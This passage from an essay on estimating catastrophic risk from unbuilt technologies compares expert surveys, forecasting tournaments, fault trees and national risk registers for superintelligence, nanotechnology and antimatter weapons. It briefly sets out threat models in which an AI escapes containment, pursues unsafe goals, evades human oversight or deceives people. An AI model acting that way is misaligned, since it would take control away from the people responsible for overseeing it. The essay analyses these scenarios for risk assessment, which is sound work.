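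The companies hold much of the evidence for either conclusion. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration is hard to see from Anthropic's public models alone. Governments that want to know whether AI is approaching superintelligence will therefore need inspectors with access to the unreleased models and the unredacted data.

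## Whether probabilities can be given before a technology exists

A ranked list needs a likelihood for each entry. Assessors can estimate the likelihood of floods and earthquakes from records of past events, but an unbuilt technology has no record. Researchers have tried four substitutes. In an expert survey, specialists each give their best guess. In a forecasting tournament, participants also exchange arguments and can win prizes for accurate or persuasive answers. A fault tree diagrams the conditions that would have to combine to cause a disaster. In scenario-based underwriting, one group describes an imagined disaster in detail and insurers estimate its likelihood and cost. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, advise companies to use several techniques.

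### The 2008 Oxford survey

In July 2008, people attending a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford filled in an informal questionnaire about the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, report these medians:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
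| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

The questionnaire did not cover antimatter. Respondents could add other dangers, and someone suggested "risks from physics research", but the suggestions Sandberg and Bostrom report do not include antimatter weapons.

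The nanotechnology figures are surprisingly high. A 25% chance that such weapons kill a million people by 2100 implies at least a 25% chance that someone builds them by then. It is also odd that the median for extinction through nanotechnology weapons is higher than the median for all wars.

Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the survey results "with a grain of salt". They excluded blank answers, although some respondents may have meant them as zero. This matters most for a technology that many specialists consider impossible. If a third of respondents had left the nanotechnology question blank and meant zero, the true median would be the 25th percentile of the reported answers. If more than half had done so, it would be zero. Sandberg and Bostrom also warned of biases, such as the tendency to overrate dangers that come easily to mind. They do not say how many people answered.

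People who choose to attend a conference on catastrophe may also be unusually worried about it. An older survey of AI researchers, which reappeared online as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. Assuming that human-level machine intelligence would exist, the group labelled "AGI" put the chance that its long-term effect would be an existential catastrophe at 24%, compared with 8% for the "TOP100" group.

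### Superforecasters and specialists

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much more careful exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 169 participants from June to October. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or biology. The others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about short-term political and economic questions. They worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another.

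The institute could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for distant questions it rewarded the participants who best predicted the others' answers. This encourages people to understand opposing views, but a group could score well by sharing the same mistake.

The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in 2023. The overall figures below come from its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and the AI figures come from a summary that Hadshar wrote with the institute. A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

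| Median forecast for 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---:|---:|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The AI specialists thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The summary gives no separate figures for antimatter or molecular nanotechnology, though participants mentioned nanobots as one way AI might kill people.

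Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views. The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. In its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12%.

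By September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's shorter-range forecasts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and specialists had underestimated AI. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and specialists 8.6%. Both groups had also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. The machines captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.6 million from specialists. Assessors therefore can't correct such forecasts by assuming that every new technology will arrive sooner than people expect.

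Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a rule that always predicted no change. Their accuracy also had almost no correlation with their views on extinction. The superforecasters' poor record on AI benchmarks is a reason to doubt their forecasts of AI progress, but it does not show that the specialists were right about extinction.

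Small changes in a question's wording may affect estimates even more than who answers. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity beneath the announcement, expected the effect to be smaller for tournament participants, who were more used to such questions, but the institute had not tested this.

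### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The institute now surveys a standing group of AI experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Even so, most of the panel's forecasts implied much slower progress than AI company leaders' warnings that superintelligence was imminent. The experts also disagreed widely. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

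In May and June 2026 the institute asked the panel about catastrophe under different assumptions about AI progress. With slow progress, AI in 2030 would be a capable assistant. With rapid progress, it would match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's chance that AI causes the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period:

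| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Experts and superforecasters now largely agree about less extreme events. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. This agreement does not show that they have settled their dispute about extinction, an event with no precedent.

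### One calculation for three technologies

Asking about catastrophe under an assumed rate of progress separates two questions, whether a technology will arrive and how dangerous it would be. An assessor can go a step further and multiply three probabilities:

P = F × B × C

F is the chance that the laws of nature allow a working version of the technology. B is the chance that, if they do, someone builds it by 2100. C is the chance that, once built, it kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The ranges below only illustrate the calculation. The last column gives the product of the three lowest values and the product of the three highest.

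| Technology | F: feasible | B: built by 2100 if feasible | C: catastrophe if built | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Antimatter weapons | 100% | 0.001–1% | 0.1–1% | 0.000001–0.01% |
| Molecular nanotechnology | 1–70% | 10–80% | 2–20% | 0.002–11% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 80–100% | 30–90% | 1–50% | 0.24–45% |

A different factor causes most of the uncertainty in each row. For antimatter weapons, the widest range is for B, where the highest value is 1,000 times the lowest. Physicists know that antimatter explodes, and the weapons would add little to existing nuclear arsenals, so the main doubt is whether anyone will make enough antimatter. For molecular nanotechnology, the widest range is for F, because specialists still dispute whether the proposed chemistry would work. For superintelligence, the widest range is for C. Companies are already trying to build it, but even people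 who expect them to succeed disagree about what would happen next.

The calculation shows which discoveries would change the ranges most. If experiments raised the lowest reasonable value of F for nanotechnology from 1% to 50%, the bottom of its range would rise from 0.002% to 0.1%. A proof that superintelligence is possible would change its range little, because most assessors already think it probably is.

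Splitting the probability into steps also helps to test the 2008 survey's figure of a 5% chance of extinction from nanotechnology weapons. Someone could reach that figure by assuming a 50% chance that the weapons are feasible, a 50% chance that someone then builds them and a 20% chance that they then kill everyone. But anyone who thinks the weapons have less than a 5% chance of being feasible can't consistently accept it.

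The three rows are not independent, so an assessor should not simply add them up. If a superintelligence designed the first nanofactory and used it to kill people, the total would count the same disaster twice.

### When the analysis itself is wrong

The lowest result for antimatter weapons, 0.000001%, is 1 in 100 million. The formula from Ord and colleagues, described earlier, allows for flaws in the reasoning behind such a figure. They divide the possible flaws into three kinds, which gives

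P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

The theory is the general science, and the model applies it to a particular case. Calculation mistakes are common even when lives depend on the answer. Ord and colleagues cite hospital studies suggesting that about 1–2% of drug doses are wrong, and they think one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations is a reasonable guess for risk analysis. CERN's web page on antimatter contains a calculation mistake that understates a year's supply of antiprotons by a factor of about twelve.

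For antimatter weapons, the theory is well tested. The model is weaker, because it assumes that people will go on making antimatter in roughly the way they do now. Suppose an assessor is 99.9% sure of the theory, 95% sure of the model and 99% sure of the calculations. The whole argument is then about 94% likely to be sound. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 when the argument fails, flawed reasoning contributes

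0.06 × 0.0001 = 0.000006

or about 1 in 170,000. That is some 600 times the original estimate, and more precise calculations of antimatter output would barely reduce it.

A second, independent argument would help more. One such argument is that governments have little reason to build antimatter bombs when nuclear weapons are far cheaper. If it has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both arguments fail is about 0.6%, and the contribution falls to about 1 in 1.7 million.

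This reasoning limits how low a credible estimate can go, but the limit depends on a guess about what happens if the argument fails. The reasoning also matters little for larger risks. Ord and colleagues point out that it might change an estimate of 10% to 10.001%.

### A fault tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, borrowed a method that engineers use for nuclear power stations. They start with the disaster and work backwards through the conditions that could produce it. In their model, an AI that can improve itself becomes superintelligent, gains enough power to dominate the world and uses that power to cause a catastrophe. Six things must all be true:

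1. It is possible for AI to reach superintelligence by improving itself.
2. Someone builds an AI that can start the process.
3. Attempts to contain the AI fail.
4. People fail to give it safe goals.
5. It does not develop safe goals by itself.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on its unsafe goals.

Each condition has its own branches. Containment could fail, for instance, because the developers never tried to contain the AI or because it escaped. An AND gate joins conditions that must all hold, and an analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one condition is enough, an OR gate joins them, and the analyst calculates the chance that at least one holds.

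Barrett and Baum put no numbers on the tree because they considered many of them too uncertain. In places they did not even know which gate to use. They list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into an AI before it starts improving itself, including safe goals and goals that stay the same as it improves. One measure might be enough, or all four might be necessary. Suppose each has a 30% chance of failing, independently of the others. If any one is enough, the AI is unsafe only when all four fail:

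0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8%

If all four are necessary, a single failure makes it unsafe:

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%

The same guesses about each measure therefore give results that differ almost a hundredfold. A survey of final percentages alone would not show this disagreement about how the measures work together.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put numbers on a chain of this kind, which Hadshar summarises. He gave a 65% chance that it would be possible and affordable by 2070 to build the sort of advanced AI he had in mind. He gave an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to build it, a 40% chance that a version that did not seek power would be much harder to build, and a 65% chance that some systems would then seek power in very damaging ways. Multiplying these gives about a 14% chance of all four. Raising each figure by ten percentage points gives 25%, and lowering each by ten gives 6%.

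Koessler and Schuett think fault trees alone may be too simple, because an AI catastrophe could also depend on economic and political factors that affect one another. Companies in a race, for example, might neglect both containment and safe goals, so the failures would not be independent. A fault tree still helps in deciding what to watch, because it lists the conditions that must hold before the disaster can happen.

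### Underwriting imagined disasters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different difficulty, which is that assessors can't estimate the chance of a disaster nobody has thought of. People also tend to assume that the worst past event is the worst that can happen. The paper therefore proposes that organisations regularly invent catastrophe scenarios and have underwriters assess them.

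Their model is an exercise for insurers under the US terrorism insurance programme. One scenario describes a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and a stated amount of radioactive caesium at a named street corner in Atlanta. It specifies the time, the wind and the area of contamination, and the insurers estimate what they would have to pay.

For AI, the procedure would run as follows:

1. An agency writes a detailed account of a catastrophe, including who does what and where someone could have prevented it.
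2. Underwriters, working independently of the writers, estimate its probability and the losses it would cause.
3. The agency combines these figures with evidence from real events and publishes the result.
4. The agency writes a new scenario, and the process starts again.

Carpenter and colleagues also calculate what an analyst misses by not doing this. If an imagined event happens λ times a year on average and causes a loss of ξ each time, its expected annual loss is λξ. An analyst who would have noticed only a share π of that risk underestimates it by

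(1 − π)λξ

If an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $500 billion, the expected loss is $500 million a year. An analyst who noticed only a fifth of the risk would miss $400 million of that expected loss.

This calculation measures the careless analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate, not the true risk. If the underwriters are wrong, the analyst who ignored the scenario could be closer to the truth. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that there is no real disaster to check these estimates against and that worried underwriters might exaggerate them.

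The Atlanta exercise is also a better precedent for estimating losses than probabilities, because the insurers mainly had to estimate what the attack would cost. Underwriters could do the same for an antimatter bomb in a city, since physicists can calculate the explosion, but they would have no better way than anyone else to estimate the chance that somebody builds one. The proposal is mainly useful for finding dangers and describing them precisely enough for others to criticise.

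### Whether officials should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They considered three ways to justify a probability. The first is to use data on similar events, as insurers do for car accidents, but there are no similar cases for extinction caused by AI. The second is to use theory. Astronomers estimate the risk of an asteroid impact partly from well-tested physics, but no comparable theory predicts what advanced AI will do. The third is personal judgement, but nobody can test how well people estimate the probability of an event that has never happened.

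Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), who are leading researchers on forecasting, share part of this concern. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* describes forecasting tournaments as "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback is slow and good substitutes for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The tournament later that year supported this view, since the participants could not agree and nobody could determine who was right.

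One reply is that officials who refuse to state a probability still make a judgement about the danger. A minister who spends nothing on it has in effect decided that it is too unlikely, or too hard to reduce, to deserve the money. Stating a probability at least lets other people see and challenge the assumption.

People can also agree on what to do while disagreeing about the odds. The tournament's participants said how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks and how they would assign 100 new researchers. Both specialists and superforecasters gave AI the largest share, despite their eightfold disagreement about the probability of extinction. After the tournament, however, the superforecasters were asked to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody had yet spent anything on such risks, and they put nuclear weapons first. They may therefore have favored AI in the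 tournament because they thought work on its risks was underfunded in 2022, rather than because they considered it the greatest danger.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a figure such as 3% is too uncertain to justify a costly law by itself, or to rank AI above a danger rated at 2%. Their criticism is weaker against broad bands, but even these can be too precise. On the British register's five-band scale, the illustrative range for superintelligence runs from the second-lowest band to the highest, and the range for nanotechnology covers four bands. Only the range for antimatter weapons fits in a single band, the lowest, and it would stay there after the allowance for flawed reasoning.

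Assessors can get more reliable numbers by asking about nearer events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that forecasters "cannot be calibrated on AGI directly" and recommends tracking their accuracy on intermediate questions with clear answers. Assessors might ask whether any laboratory will produce 10¹⁶ antiprotons in a year by 2040, or, for nanotechnology, whether three independent laboratories will build the same three-dimensional object from a few thousand atoms and publish their error rates. The answers would narrow the widest range in each technology's row. For superintelligence, the closest substitutes are questions about smaller AI disasters, and nobody knows how well those predict a much larger one.

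## How official and expert lists treat unbuilt technologies

People who compile threat lists decide what to include by simple rules, such as how soon a disaster could happen or whether emergency services could respond to it. They rarely start from probabilities like those in a forecasting tournament. Their rules largely explain why AI is on almost every major list, molecular nanotechnology has been on a few, and antimatter weapons seem to be on none.

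The lists in the table come from several kinds of organisation. The Global Challenges Foundation, which the businessman László Szombatfalvy started in 2012, published *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015). The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) presents the views of more than 1,300 experts. Willis and colleagues wrote their assessment for the US government. British officials keep a register for emergencies and a separate analysis of slow-moving dangers.

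| List | What gets a danger included | Time horizon | AI | Molecular nanotechnology | Antimatter weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Challenges Foundation, 2015 | It could end civilisation, and people can reduce the risk | No fixed limit | Yes | Yes, as "Nanotechnology" | No |
| Willis and colleagues, 2024 | The American statute covers it | 30 years | Yes, including "unaligned artificial general intelligence" | No | No |
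| UK government, chronic risks, 2025 | It does lasting harm over many years | Up to 20 years and beyond | Yes | No | No |
| World Economic Forum, 2026 | It is on a set list of 33 risks | To 2026, 2028 and 2036 | Yes | Not by name | No |
| UK government, emergencies, 2026 | It is a plausible national emergency | 2 or 5 years | Only as a chronic risk | Not named in the official guide | Not named in the official guide |

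None of these lists has an entry called "superintelligence". The Global Challenges Foundation came closest in 2015, when it warned about machines with "human-level intelligence" and said that such "extreme intelligences could not easily be controlled", according to The Guardian's *Artificial intelligence and nanotechnology 'threaten civilisation'* (2015). The World Economic Forum's entry, which the chemical-compliance company 3E gives as "adverse outcomes of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies", could cover harms ranging from biased hiring software to human extinction.

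### A category for technologies still to come

The 2015 list had the clearest rule for admitting technologies that did not exist. Its main authors were Dennis Pamlin of the foundation and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University, and Seth Baum helped to design the method. They were looking for risks with "infinite impact", by which they meant a possible end to civilisation or to all human life. They worked in five steps:

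1. They searched the academic literature and drew up a list of 178 relevant books and reports.
2. They kept the dangers for which someone had estimated an impact that large.
3. They removed any danger whose probability or impact people could not change.
4. They compared the result with the priorities of 19 organisations that work on several global dangers.
5. They asked experts at two workshops what to add or remove.

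They then sorted the twelve surviving risks into four groups. The "emerging" group contained synthetic biology, nanotechnology, AI and "unknown consequences", where science was not yet advanced enough to pose a severe threat but probably soon would be. Inclusion in this group requires a forecast, but not a working device or a past disaster. For nanotechnology, the forecast of "soon" now looks premature.

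Pamlin and Armstrong did not settle how bad a disaster had to be to be included. Experts tentatively suggested a threshold of two billion people dying fairly quickly, because a shock of that size might lead to a general collapse. But to explain why they left out tsunamis and chemical pollution, Pamlin and Armstrong used a threshold of two billion people "negatively affected", which is much easier to reach.

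The third step excluded nearby gamma-ray bursts and false vacuum collapse, a hypothetical event that would spread at the speed of light and destroy every organised structure in its path, because nobody could do anything about either. That is sensible in a report meant to encourage action, but it means that the list omits some of the worst dangers anyone has imagined.

### What the workshops changed

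The first workshop took place in January 2014 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and the second took place the next day at the London office of the insurer Munich Re. The participants removed nothing from the list and added "global system collapse", although there was little research on what such a collapse would do. Experts in a workshop can accept a danger without data if they find the argument for it convincing. This makes it easier to include unbuilt technologies, but it also gives a lot of influence to whoever chooses the participants.

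Pamlin and Armstrong thank Drexler, among others, for his help. Nanotechnology had already done well in the literature search, so it would be wrong to conclude that he or Bostrom's institute put it on the list. Baum's team checked 22 earlier surveys of global dangers and ten World Economic Forum reports, which they counted as one source. Nanotechnology appeared in 13 of these sources and AI in 11. Of the 19 organisations, seven worked on nanotechnology and five on AI.

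Those counts show how much attention each subject received, not how strong the evidence was. The team counted any passage that came close to describing a global danger, so a brief mention of nanotechnology counted as much as a whole chapter. Writers on catastrophe also read one another, so several of the 13 sources may have repeated the same few arguments.

### How nanotechnology dropped off

The foundation kept AI in its later reports but soon dropped nanotechnology as a main entry. *Global Challenges Annual Report 2018* lists AI, solar geoengineering and "unknown risks" in its contents, but not nanotechnology. In *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021*, AI has a seven-page chapter, while "mature nanotechnology" has two pages near the end, between short pieces on black holes and quantum computing. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2022* no longer includes nanotechnology or the entry for unknown risks.

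The contents pages don't include a reason for these changes. Most likely, AI was advancing quickly and molecular nanotechnology was not, so editors with limited space chose AI. Pamlin and Armstrong had said in 2015 that risks would leave the list if people took steps to make them less likely or less harmful, but nobody had taken such steps against molecular nanotechnology. The sceptical reviews by the British academies and the American research council don't explain its removal either, because they came out about a decade before the foundation first listed nanotechnology.

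The Global Challenges Foundation has since narrowed its focus further, to five risks: climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, near-Earth asteroids and the use of AI in military decisions. Pandemics and supervolcanoes are no longer on the list, but their omission doesn't imply that pandemics have become safe. The current AI entry is also much narrower than the one from 2015. It would cover a system that recommends a nuclear strike, but probably not a civilian superintelligence that escaped its developers' control.

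### What a long horizon lets in

A short horizon can remove a future danger completely. Suppose that a technology cannot exist for ten years and that, from then on, it has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster each year. Its probability over the next five years is zero. Over 30 years it is

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%

which would put it in the third of the five likelihood bands on the British scale.

The American statute has the longer horizon and broad wording. Willis and colleagues note that it covers risks from the "use and development of emerging technologies", a phrase that could easily include molecular nanotechnology. In a footnote, they say they took it to mean AI and synthetic biology, without explaining why. They then searched the literature only on the six hazards they had chosen, so the search could not have added a seventh.

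The UN hazard catalogue has a similar limitation. Researchers narrowed the 302 hazards in an earlier edition to ten that might escalate into a global catastrophe. Because they started from that list, they could not have found a technology that its compilers had left out.

Willis and colleagues doubted that even a careful survey of experts would give reliable probabilities for very new risks. They focused on how each hazard could unfold, an approach some researchers call a "storyline". This made it easier to include dangers with no history, so unaligned artificial general intelligence, meaning a highly capable AI whose goals conflict with human interests, could appear in the same comparison as asteroids. With a storyline, assessors can also see which steps they understand and where someone might intervene. But a well-told story can make a remote danger seem likely, as Nordmann feared.

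Even this report's list of six hazards omits dangers that Willis and colleagues took seriously. They use severe solar storms, for example, to illustrate how governments can manage a risk.

### Why emergency registers leave them out

The UK government published its latest National Risk Register on 14 July 2026. It has 95 entries, of which 87 stand alone and eight are linked scenarios. Four features of the register make it hard for an unbuilt technology to be included.

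Official risk lists can leave out unbuilt technologies because they cover only the next two or five years, and because they use a reasonable worst-case scenario, which excludes highly unlikely extremes. Excluding those extremes makes sense when deciding how many hospital beds to prepare, but for some technologies the unlikely extreme is the whole reason for concern. If officials describe the plausible worst case for AI as a large cyber attack, emergency planners can use that scenario, but it doesn't cover superintelligence.

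Officials also rely heavily on recent events. The UK government added entries for "digital resilience failure" after the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, and for a cyber attack on water infrastructure after reports of attacks on water companies. It revised its entry on a national power cut after the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Learning from disasters is sensible, but it can't help officials assess a technology that has not caused one.

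Finally, the process depends on "risk owners", who must supply evidence each time the government updates the register. Some department is clearly responsible for floods or epidemics, but if none is responsible for a technology, nobody has the job of writing its scenario or arguing for its inclusion.

The public register is also a deliberately incomplete version of a classified assessment. The UK government says that it does not publish or individually list some highly sensitive areas, so readers cannot tell from the register whether officials have considered an omitted weapon.

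### The British argument about AI

The UK government classes AI as a chronic risk and assesses chronic risks separately. In an earlier edition of the register, the Cabinet Office explained that it left these risks out to make the document more useful to emergency planners. The government also says that traditional estimates of probability and impact work less well for risks that last for years.

The AI entry in the separate analysis concentrates on bias, job losses, fraud, disinformation, cyber attacks, biological weapons and an arms race between countries. It does not mention superintelligence or a loss of human control, although the analysis could easily accommodate superintelligence. Officials used workshops on possible futures, and they advise organisations to imagine how several risks might combine over 20 years or more. They also recommend an exercise in which participants reject nothing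 as too improbable.

Other parts of the British state have addressed loss of control over AI more directly. The House of Lords Library quotes a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, that autonomous AI systems might in future "evade human oversight and control". In February 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis (2026), a Cabinet Office minister, replied for the government in *Artificial Intelligence* that it kept all the register's risks under review and already treated AI as a chronic risk. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI risk register, which did include loss of control.

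His answer shows that officials have considered the danger. But he did not say why it belonged in a department's register rather than the national one, or how the department had rated it. When the government published the new edition in July, its guide described several new entries, including threats to democracy and disruption of the criminal justice system, but loss of control was not among them. The guide says only that officials monitor how AI affects the risks already listed, for example by making cyber attacks faster and easier to launch.

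The government could defend this by arguing that an emergency register should contain emergencies that someone can plan for. Willis and colleagues had the same difficulty with AI. They listed ways to improve response and recovery for every other hazard, but for AI they wrote "not applicable" because they were too uncertain about what would happen.

The word "chronic" is harder to defend. It suits gradual harms such as job losses, but an AI could escape control within hours. The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 was a discrete event that needed an urgent response. The government could base a reasonable worst-case scenario on a larger version of that attack without taking a position on superintelligence.

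Officials also use scenarios, which do not involve scoring. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes several ways AI might develop, and departments use such scenarios to test whether their policies would still work. The office first wrote a set in 2023 but did not publish it until April 2025. That is a long delay in a fast-changing field, although departments could use the scenarios in the meantime.

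Some researchers want national assessments to cover longer time horizons, involve more outside experts and members of the public, and be less secret. Longer horizons would do the most to get unbuilt technologies included. Wider consultation might not help, because members of the public may know little about a machine described only in technical papers.

### Asking experts what worries them

The World Economic Forum instead works from a set list. Between 12 August and 22 September 2025, its *Global Risks Perception Survey 2025-2026* (2026) asked people in business, government, universities and civil society to consider 33 risks. The Forum changed only one name on the list that year, replacing "cyber espionage and warfare" with "cyber insecurity". Keeping the list stable lets the organisers compare answers from different years, but it makes them slower to add new risks.

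Pamlin and Armstrong criticised earlier editions of this survey in 2015. Respondents had rated each risk's likelihood over ten years and its impact on scales from 1 to 4, but nobody had told them what the numbers meant. A business executive might have been thinking about lost profits and an epidemiologist about deaths. They concluded that the survey measured how people perceive risks rather than the risks themselves. They also found that it included little or nothing about unlikely dangers with enormous consequences, among them nanotechnology and AI.

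The forum largely agrees with the first point. It presents the results as perceptions, which can show what concerns different groups and may encourage them to work together. The second point is now weaker for AI, which has its own entry and, in the World Economic Forum's 2026 report, a section called "AI at large". But AI gained this coverage after it had become an everyday subject. Such a survey records informed people's worries well, but it is unlikely to give early warning of risks they have not yet noticed.

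The Doomsday Clock also depends on expert opinion, though it has no fixed list. Each year a board at the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* decides how close to set the clock to midnight, which symbolizes global catastrophe. In January 2026 the board set it at 85 seconds to midnight, citing nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and AI. It also discussed "mirror life", bacteria that scientists might one day build from mirror images of natural molecules, so it is willing to consider unbuilt technologies. However, it has no published test for choosing them, and readers cannot tell whether it rejected an omitted technology or never discussed it.

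### Entries for the unknown

Some lists have a general entry meant to cover risks their compilers don't yet know about or understand. Pamlin and Armstrong called theirs "unknown consequences" in the 2015 list. Vice quoted examples including a pollutant that makes everyone sterile, a video game so addictive that players die, animals with greatly increased intelligence and hostile aliens. Pamlin and Armstrong also put dangerous physics experiments and unforeseen technologies there until more was known about them. The World Economic Forum has an entry for harm from "frontier technologies", which could include nanotechnology but doesn't name it.

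The British register has a more useful version, "Disease X", which stands for a pandemic caused by a pathogen that nobody has identified. Officials can plan for it without knowing the pathogen because any new pandemic would probably fill hospitals, keep staff at home and require a vaccine.

Unknown technologies have little in common. Preparations for a runaway nanomachine would do little against a deceptive AI, apart from general measures such as food stores and reliable communications. A general entry for unknown technologies is therefore a reminder that the list is incomplete, but it doesn't identify a particular technology to watch, so an assessor who is worried about molecular nanotechnology should list it by name.

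### No sign of antimatter

Baum's team sorted the dangers in earlier surveys into 34 types. The types included extraterrestrials, interstellar clouds and the end of a simulated universe, but not antimatter weapons. High-energy physics was one of the more common types, but Pamlin and Armstrong describe it as the fear that experiments might create black holes or strangelets, not as a fear of weapons. The team counted even loose references to a danger, so few if any of the surveys' writers can have treated antimatter weapons as a separate threat.

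Antimatter weapons could reasonably be left out. Pamlin and Armstrong did not give a danger its own entry if its damage would closely resemble that from one already listed, and an antimatter bomb would do much the same damage as a nuclear weapon. The foundation's 2018 entry for "weapons of mass destruction" would also cover a large enough antimatter bomb under the UN's 1948 definition. But none of these compilers explains the omission. They may have judged the weapon impractical, counted it with nuclear weapons or never thought of it.

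## What happened when dangers were assessed in advance

Listing an unbuilt technology in a risk assessment is worthwhile only if studying it early does some good. Scientists have occasionally done such studies, with mixed results in the several cases old enough to evaluate. Physicists correctly judged that an atomic bomb was possible and then built one. Biologists paused experiments that proved much safer than they had feared.

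### The atomic bomb

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Physicists in his laboratory had split lithium atoms with fast protons the year before, but nearly all the protons missed, so the experiment used far more energy than it released. Rutherford was right about that method, but the physicist Leo Szilard later recalled that a newspaper report of the speech set him thinking about another method, the neutron chain reaction.

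CERN also based its "No" to antimatter bombs on known methods. Rutherford's mistake doesn't show that CERN is wrong, but an assessor who rejects a technology should record which methods the rejection covers.

Even after fission was discovered, most physicists thought a bomb would need tonnes of uranium, too much for an aircraft to carry. In autumn 1939 Rudolf Peierls, a physicist at the University of Birmingham, published a theory of critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction, but he did not put numbers into it, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*. Physicists changed their minds because of a narrower question that his colleague Otto Frisch asked him around February 1940: what would happen in a large sample of pure uranium-235, the rare form of the metal that splits most readily?

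In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) told the British government that a uranium-235 bomb could match 1,000 tons of dynamite and would probably destroy life across the centre of a big city. They calculated that about 600 grams of uranium-235 would be enough. The true critical mass of a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms, some 80 times their figure. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) judges the estimate far too low but the analysis fundamentally sound. The error made the necessary factory look much cheaper than it was, but the main conclusion held because an aircraft could also carry 50 kilograms.

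Frisch and Peierls also advised that if Germany had such a weapon, the best reply would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". The government's MAUD Committee examined the idea and reported in July 1941 that a bomb was practicable, could be ready by the end of 1943 and would probably be decisive in the war. Britain shared the findings with the United States, which tested the first bomb in July 1945, about a year and a half later than the committee had estimated.

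The forecast was impressive, but it is much harder to argue that it reduced the danger. The German army had decided by 1942 that uranium research would not produce a weapon in time for the war, so the race that Frisch and Peierls feared had only one serious competitor. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that Germany had no significant bomb programme, he left the American project, but hardly anyone else did. Soviet spies had obtained the MAUD findings in 1941, so the assessment also informed the Soviet Union, the next rival.

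The early warning was defensible because physicists had already published the discovery of fission, so several governments would have investigated it anyway, and nobody in Britain could know in 1940 how little Germany would achieve. Early recognition also made some restraint possible. In 1940 Szilard persuaded the physicist Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists relied on their own faulty measurement and chose heavy water, which was scarce, so the secrecy may have slowed them. On balance, early recognition probably brought the bomb forward by some years, because the only remedy proposed by the people who recognised the danger was to build the same weapon.

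### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

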